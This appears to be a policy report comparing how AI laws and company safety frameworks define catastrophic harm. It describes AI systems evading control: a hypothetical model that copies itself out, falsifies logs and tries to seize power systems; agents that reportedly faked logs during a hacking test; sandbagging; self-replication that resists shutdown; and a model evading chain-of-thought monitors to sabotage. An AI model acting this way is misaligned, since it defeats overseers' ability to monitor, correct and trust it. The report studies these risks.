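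There is some evidence that warnings work. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, but it contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned training run.

Warnings also have limits. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals kept growing for two decades after the missile crisis. Beckstead acknowledged that a Level 1 disaster might serve as a warning, but doubted that this would outweigh the damage. He observed that people often cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for pandemic preparation, but that it did much less to raise concern about nuclear weapons. A disaster can also distract from other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite writers who worried that governments preoccupied with COVID-19 were neglecting climate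 change and nuclear proliferation.

The size of an incident also affects the response to it. A minor one can frighten a company or government while leaving it fully able to respond, but a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would cripple many of the institutions that needed to learn from it. The kind of incident probably matters even more. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 20 million people would almost certainly lead to stricter controls on synthetic DNA, but it might do little to prevent an AI takeover. A failed attempt by an AI system to escape human control could teach developers more about the risk of takeover without killing anyone.

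## Death and damage thresholds in AI laws and bills

Three US states set a minimum size of disaster in their laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53 is in force, and similar acts in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Human extinction and a disaster with 51 victims both exceed that threshold, so the laws don't prioritize extinction over mass-casualty harm or the reverse. Which disasters they cover depends more on the rest of the definition's wording than on the numbers.

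### California's definition, clause by clause

The text AGORA reproduces defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

The statute sets no probability threshold for "foreseeable" or "material". A developer might treat a 10% chance of 60 deaths as material and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as too remote to plan for, even though, with 8 billion people alive, the first risk amounts to six expected deaths and the second to 8,000. A developer that thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone can therefore leave extinction out of its plans without obviously breaking the law.

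A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the main cause. For example, it could do so by solving a problem that a cult's virologists couldn't, even if they did most of the work on the pathogen themselves. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it includes stolen models and models that only the company's own staff use.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet the threshold. California's legislative papers often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths", which makes it sound higher than it is. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data or stolen cryptocurrency could count towards the $1 billion, but the law excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price.

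The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out some obvious ways AI could kill more than 50 people. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition because the criminal was supervising the model. The definition probably excludes honest mistakes too. For example, a faulty AI-written update that switched off ventilators would be neither one of the listed crimes nor an escape from control. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought errors in critical infrastructure were among the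 most likely causes of an AI disaster.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk: those from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, those from harm that a model and other software cause together if the model didn't materially contribute, and those from lawful activity of the federal government. The last exception matters for escalation. If the US military lawfully used a model to plan a strike and the strike led to a war, the deaths in that war wouldn't count, even if millions of people died.

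The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, reports that business groups objected to this focus on large developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build powerful models. Those groups had an interest in weakening the bill, but their point is sound, because the deadliness of a virus designed with a model's help doesn't depend on the developer's revenue.

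### What the definition requires

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, how it protects unreleased models, and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

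Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Employees who work on these risks can warn the state about a specific and substantial danger without facing retaliation. Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the planning and reporting rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

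None of this prohibits releasing a dangerous model. A company could publish its conclusion that a model might help someone kill a thousand people and release it anyway, unless the company's own framework ruled that out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for setting no minimum level of safety and says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

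SB 53's threshold determines which risks a company must plan for and disclose. The law's duties add to those under other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights, so the threshold doesn't permit a company to cause 50 casualties. Suppose a developer can foresee that its model might contribute to 40 deaths but sees no risk of more. It needn't address that risk in its framework, but if the deaths occur, the families can sue and prosecutors can bring charges just as they could before the law existed.

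A plan for large disasters often prevents smaller ones too. A filter that stops a model from helping with a pandemic virus also stops it from helping with a toxin that would kill five people. In practice, the planning duty therefore covers some harms below the threshold, but only those with the same causes as the larger ones.

### Where the numbers came from

California's first attempt, SB 1047, did not specify a number of deaths. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if they caused "mass casualties". For cyberattacks and crimes that a model committed by itself, the only threshold was $500 million in damage. Later versions added mass casualties to those categories.

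The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) in August of that year, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version the legislature sent him does not define "mass casualties" in its list of terms. It also covers "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which would have let a court consider a disaster that the bill does not list.

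The table shows how the threshold changed.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | What counts as one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
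| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

The legislature's papers don't explain the figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) argues for the bill by quoting warnings about human extinction, including the Center for AI Safety's statement. It then describes the bill's test, mass casualties or massive economic damage, as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, but doesn't say why massive damage begins at $500 million.

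A year later, the committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described 100 casualties or $1 billion as a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations". That explains why a legislator might want a high number, but not why it should be 100. By September the casualty threshold had dropped to 50. The committee's analysis of the final bill lists 13 ways amendments had narrowed it, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The change from 100 to 50 isn't on the list, presumably because it made the law broader, and the committee doesn't discuss it anywhere else.

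The summaries prepared for the final votes don't explain the figure either. The Senate summary, *SB 53* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), and the Assembly summary, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), both give the final numbers in brackets.

New York's original RAISE Act probably influenced SB 53's July draft. The state's legislature had passed it in June 2025 with the same threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The later halving of the casualty threshold is harder to explain. Negotiators may have accepted a lower casualty threshold in exchange for counting only one incident at a time, since the same amendments removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which made it harder to reach the threshold by adding up many small harms. But I know of no evidence that they made such a bargain.

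The committee did explain its choice of causes. A working group that Newsom appointed after his veto had advised legislators to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee argued that each listed cause involves something that once required expert knowledge. That argument supports including weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but it would apply equally to a threshold of 10 casualties or 10,000.

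SB 53 set a more definite casualty threshold than SB 1047 but attached lighter consequences to crossing it. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the maximum fine would have been at least $10 million for the models the bill covered. Under SB 53, a risk above the threshold leads mainly to paperwork. A low casualty threshold makes more sense for a planning duty than for a ban, because planning for a disaster that never happens costs a company far less than withholding a product.

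SB 53 doesn't require anyone to review its death and damage thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but this duty doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the thresholds. SB 53 also doesn't adjust for inflation, although SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures. At 3% annual inflation, SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold would be worth about $740 million in today's dollars after ten years.

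### New York and Illinois

Illinois has followed New York in copying California's definition. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* dates the signing to July 6.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those in California and New York, with the same three causes and the same exceptions. The law firm thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins similarly expects the Illinois law to cover almost any developer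 that operates there and is covered in California or New York.

Three states' agreement on 50 casualties is weaker evidence for that figure than a considered consensus would be, because two of them adopted a number that the third had never publicly justified. A uniform figure is still useful to companies, which can write one framework instead of three.

Illinois did change what happens above the threshold. From 2028, large developers there will need an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Because an auditor will check whether a company has complied with its duties, the company should find it harder to ignore its framework, though it will still have written that framework itself.

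### Federal proposals

Congress could replace these state rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois has a similar arrangement but requires the federal standard to include audits as rigorous as the state's own.

The federal proposals of 2026 include a draft called the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft built around a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. A duty of care can work without a death threshold. A court can consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been and what it would have cost to prevent, so 40 foreseeable deaths would matter almost as much as 60, and extinction would matter far more than either. However, a company may not learn what counts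 as reasonable until after someone has sued it.

Anthropic supported SB 53 but told California's legislators that it would prefer federal regulation, and it later drafted a federal bill. Under that draft, a court could block a model, but only above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft takes this threshold from California, which uses it to decide what companies must write about.

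That change makes the exact figure much more important. A company that foresees 45 deaths avoids some planning and disclosure under SB 53, but it would avoid an injunction under Anthropic's draft. The threshold would also be harder to apply, since a judge would have to decide before any disaster whether a model's risk was above or below 50 casualties. But a court order could prevent a disaster that a $1 million fine for a missing document might not.

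A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would instead ban superintelligence. Nobody would need to predict how many people a system might kill, but someone would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. The capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed raise a similar problem. The ban would not address a less capable model that helped terrorists make a virus. It suits people who worry mainly about extinction or loss of control, while the state laws suit people who want companies to prepare for many kinds of large disaster.

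### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to manage "systemic risk", which it defines without using a number of deaths. Such risks come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the act presumes such risk in models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

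The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how developers can comply with the act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets them. Every signatory with a sufficiently capable model must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a model could present that risk without endangering anyone's life.

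Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The code gives companies a great deal of discretion because they set their own criteria for what is acceptable. A fixed numerical threshold would leave them less discretion, but only for harms that can be counted.

Under the European reporting rules, one person's death can be a serious incident if a model led to it, and so can serious damage to property or a serious breach of cybersecurity. The EU therefore sets a very low threshold for what companies should report, while using a broad description to decide what they should prepare for.

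### Many small harms

Suppose AI agents with no human supervision attack hospitals 300 times in a year, killing ten people each time. The attacks kill 3,000 people in total, but none kills more than 50.

SB 1047 would have covered this campaign because it counted a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53's July 2025 draft would probably have covered it as a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final law, coverage depends on whether a court would treat 300 attacks as one incident. Courts must interpret the law liberally, in line with its purposes, which would help anyone arguing that the campaign was one incident. But a developer's lawyers would surely point out that the legislature removed the draft wording that would have settled the question.

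The gap matters more after the attacks than before them. A model that can disable 300 hospitals one at a time could probably disable several at once, so its developer would have to plan for attacks of this kind anyway. If the agents had also escaped their developer's control, a single death or injury would make the event reportable, because SB 53 sets no 50-casualty minimum for loss of control.

Suppose instead that a popular chatbot gives bad medical advice, and 3,000 people die over three years because they put off seeing a doctor. There is no single incident, and the chatbot hasn't built a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped control. SB 53 would not require its developer to plan for these deaths or report them. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to one would make no difference, because the law doesn't cover deaths from this cause. In Europe, the deaths would raise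 a question about public health, and each could be a serious incident if investigators could trace it to the model. Ordinary product-safety and negligence law may be better suited to such harms than a law on catastrophes, but many of the events SB 53 was written to prevent would kill fewer people.

### A takeover attempt that kills nobody

Suppose a frontier model copies itself to outside servers, falsifies its activity logs and tries to seize control of power and payment systems. Engineers shut it down before anyone is hurt, and the repairs cost $20 million.

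California's planning duty covers this danger, because a model that seized a power grid could foreseeably injure more than 50 people. The reporting duty is much less certain. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or removes them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
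- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only deception could apply here, and it probably does, because the model falsified its logs. If the model had escaped through an unmonitored security gap without deceiving anyone, its developer might not have to report the escape.

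SB 53's July draft was stricter, requiring reports of any unauthorised removal of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The September amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of the California Legislature's summary. SB 1047 would have gone further, requiring reports of a model's escape, or of its acting on its own initiative, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

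Critics noticed the change. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the removal of weights a "huge, huge red flag" and thought the then-current version of New York's bill dealt with it better. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, explained that anyone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. The time between a theft and any resulting harm may therefore be the last good opportunity to prevent a disaster.

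The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a milder version of this test. The July draft would probably have made the break-in reportable, because it covered loss of control that damaged property rights, however small the damage. The enacted version requires death or injury unless the model deceived its developer. California's emergency office thought the hack fell short of the threshold. But some of OpenAI's agents had reportedly faked their logs, and the law exempts deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it, while the agents were taking a hacking evaluation. There is therefore a reasonable argument that the hack was reportable, if the models were large enough for the law to cover and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office's first annual summary of incident reports, which will not name companies, is due in January 2027.

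A successful takeover might be easier to recognise under the law than a failed one. If an AI system evaded its developer and seized factories and banks without hurting anyone, the owners would lose far more than $1 billion in property, so the event would meet the damage threshold. But the dollar figure would not measure humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future.

A gradual loss of control might never meet these thresholds. Governments and companies could lawfully hand one decision after another to AI systems until people could no longer take them back, without a crime, an escape or any single incident. Europe's code comes closer to covering this because developers who follow it assess whether people can still direct, modify and shut down a model. But they assess one model at a time, and the loss could come from thousands of separate decisions by the people who use the models.

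## How AI companies define the harm they plan for

OpenAI and Anthropic defined catastrophe for themselves before any US state did. California now requires them to plan for disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but their own safety policies cover much larger ones. OpenAI defines these by the number of deaths and the financial damage, while Anthropic uses a verbal description that includes threats to humanity's existence. Both companies use capability thresholds to decide when to act, so they don't first have to agree on how many people a model might kill.

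### OpenAI's "severe harm"

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework to protect against "catastrophic risks" (OpenAI, 2023). It defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people, and it explicitly included existential risk.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The dollar figure stayed the same and "many" became "thousands", but the definition no longer mentions existential risk. Extinction and an attack that killed 5,000 people would both exceed the threshold, and the definition doesn't rank one above the other. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That reasoning would support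 a separate, higher category for extinction, which the framework doesn't have.

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm.
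- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because they have no feasible way to remedy it.

Three capabilities qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

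In biology, a model rated High could help someone with basic technical training make a known pathogen or toxin. A model rated Critical could help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, which OpenAI says could cause millions of deaths. The Critical level therefore concerns disasters about a thousand times larger than the minimum for severe harm.

### What "measurable" leaves out

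OpenAI puts other worrying capabilities into "Research Categories". It says they either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or don't cause severe harm directly but could undermine its safeguards. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently on a test than in real use;
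- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources;
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The first four are most of what an AI system would need to escape human control. None of them has High or Critical levels, so a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, however strong, would not by itself trigger the rules that block a release. OpenAI would respond to autonomous replication by making it a tracked category, which would take a further decision.

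The gap is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, whenever a model reaches the High level in any tracked category. A model that could survive on its own against opposition would probably be good at hacking, so it would often reach the cybersecurity threshold too. But this protection depends on the dangerous model also being good at something OpenAI can test.

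Expected deaths don't determine which harms a company tracks, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved them out of its tracked categories in 2025, partly because it can't fully study them outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which are a better reason to worry less.

The 2025 version also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its criteria and often needed society-wide solutions. The last criterion, that a harm be immediate or irremediable, seems likely to exclude many slow harms. If people gradually handed their decisions to AI systems, the harm would not be immediate and could at first be remedied. By the time it could not, a company's safeguards would be too late.

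AI self-improvement is the only tracked category that OpenAI ties directly to keeping human control. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the second test would come too late, because seven months at five times the 2024 pace would contain almost three years of progress. The post also says that OpenAI hasn't defined "generational improvement" or "several months", and that no outside evaluator took part in the self-improvement assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

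The complaint about timing applies only to the second test, since a superhuman research scientist would reach the threshold as soon as OpenAI recognised it. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because OpenAI excludes some dangers on the grounds that it can't measure them well, yet describes self-improvement in terms that two careful people could apply differently.

### Anthropic's plain meaning

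Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Anthropic says it handles the thresholds in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

This wording covers an AI takeover that kills no one, which a count of deaths would miss. It is also hard to apply to harm of intermediate scale. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, but readers of Anthropic's policy could disagree about whether it destabilised global systems.

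The policy becomes more specific in its four capability thresholds:

1. Known chemical and biological weapons. An AI system could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
2. New chemical and biological weapons. An AI system could replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
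3. Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. AI systems that people rely on heavily could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.
4. Automated research. AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries.

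The first two are about mass casualties. For new weapons, Anthropic specifies consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed at least 7 million people. This is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to a harm threshold, and it is far higher than the thousands of deaths OpenAI specifies.

The third threshold concerns later loss of control, and it doesn't require anyone to be hurt at the time. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe. In terms of the risk-factor formula, Anthropic asks how much an act of sabotage would raise later risk. This measure suits existential risk much better than a count of victims does, although it is harder to estimate.

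Automated research belongs to both groups because faster AI progress could bring the weapons and the sabotage sooner. Anthropic also recommends that a developer at this level show that malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. If a small group used AI to take power permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe that began as misuse, and few death thresholds would be reached in time to stop it.

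For now, Anthropic tests for this threshold only in AI research. It will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is less than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, though the two companies measure progress differently.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's policy therefore more clearly covers a large attack on power grids that killed thousands of people, even though Anthropic's definition of harm may seem broader.

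Anthropic defines the harm it plans for more broadly than OpenAI does, but its promises are weaker than they used to be. Until February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a significant lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

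In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI accepts that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that Anthropic's new public risk reports still rely largely on the company's own account. OpenAI also has an escape clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

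### The other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is about "severe risks". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version in September 2025, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. The third version added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and dealt with models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

Meta, Microsoft and xAI had also published frameworks by the end of 2025. Meta's, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for its five criteria, focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy, and xAI's divided risks into malicious use and loss of control. The developers broadly agreed about weapons and cyberattacks but differed much more in how they treated AI systems acting on their own.

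The table compares how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define the harm they plan for. It includes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with the law.

| Document | Date | Deaths | Dollars | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version | December 2023 | "Many" people killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions | Includes existential risk |
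| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, second version | April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Neither in the definition; human control appears under self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 | $1 billion | Names loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 | No general figure; COVID-19 scale for new weapons | No figure | Names existential threats and sabotage by misaligned AI |
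| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, third version | September 2025 | No figure | No figure | Covers models that resist human direction |

### One document for the company, another for the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the plan that California requires and the public summary of the plan required of signatories to Europe's code. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This description is slightly narrower than California's definition, which also counts serious injuries, though OpenAI says the document also covers catastrophic risks as the state defines them.

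OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both its documents, with a different threshold in each. An AI-enabled attack on hospitals that killed 200 people and did $3 billion in damage would be well above the threshold in the legal document and well below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

Companies keep two documents partly because the laws don't match the companies' own views of what matters. Europe's code covers harmful manipulation, for instance, so OpenAI had to include it in the legal document a year after dropping persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation there as exploratory and has set no capability levels for it. The laws also apply only to models above certain amounts of training computation, while the Preparedness Framework has no such limit.

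When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document on May 28, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own split. It wants its policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important, not grow to cover every legal obligation.

Companies probably also have a more self-interested reason. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so an ambitious promise is riskier there than in a voluntary policy. A company can also change a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes were improvements, such as letting the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews. But if the toughest commitments are all in the document that no regulator enforces, the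 public has to rely on the company to keep them.

Whether the harm threshold is 50 deaths or thousands affects testing less than one might expect. OpenAI's legal document describes its top two risk tiers for biology and cyberattacks in almost the same words that its Preparedness Framework uses for the High and Critical levels. A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen reaches the second tier in the legal document and the High level in the framework. OpenAI evidently didn't need new biology tests for the much lower threshold, because the same abilities could be used to kill 60 people or 60,000.

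The documents differ most on loss of control. The legal document sorts it into three tiers by how well a model works alone and how well it deceives the people watching it. At the top tier, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but they are the start of a scale that the Preparedness Framework lacks.

### What happened when a model became "Critical"

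On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. On September 1, it gave a model that rating for the first time. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
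- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

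OpenAI's framework assumes that a model with these capabilities could lead to thousands of deaths, because it could let one attacker hack military or industrial systems. OpenAI therefore didn't have to show that such deaths would occur. The assumption is plausible but untested, and the rating would be the same even if the most likely attack killed no one.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After its summer pause, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before announcing the Critical rating. The rating delayed and restricted the model, but OpenAI still released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

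OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and monitored all its internal tool use, with people on call to stop it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

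An outsider can't easily judge whether this met a Critical standard, because the 2025 framework doesn't say what that standard is. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders were also the people who would bear the commercial cost of a longer delay.

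A capability threshold also fails if the company underestimates the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's tests of Astra also showed why the untracked capabilities matter. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Without such instructions it behaved better than its predecessor in most tests, but OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz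 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and self-improvement.

Monitoring is one of the main safeguards that made OpenAI willing to release a Critical model. A model's ability to evade monitoring falls under "undermining safeguards", a Research Category. OpenAI's safety argument must hold up even if the model has that ability, but no level of the ability would block a release on its own.

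When OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it expected to update it before any model became Critical. It had not updated it when it rated Astra, and it applied the conditions it had written in April 2025. In November, it was still using the same two levels. OpenAI had announced on August 18 that it would extend the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but in that announcement it did not mention a new definition of severe harm or a threshold for evading oversight.

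## Can either target be measured?

OpenAI could rate Astra Critical without estimating how likely the model was to cause thousands of deaths. Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and airliners often want such an estimate and compare it with a limit set in advance. In principle, their method works for both extinction and mass-casualty disasters, but nobody has the numbers it needs for either.

### Frequency–severity curves

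An engineer assessing a chemical plant estimates how often an accident might kill at least one person, at least ten, at least a hundred and so on. Plotting those yearly frequencies against the death tolls gives a frequency–severity curve, or F–N curve. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve should stay below it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published one point for such a line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it classes the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law uses almost the same death toll but sets no frequency. HSE based its figure on installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

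To draw a whole line, regulators can use a formula given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook:

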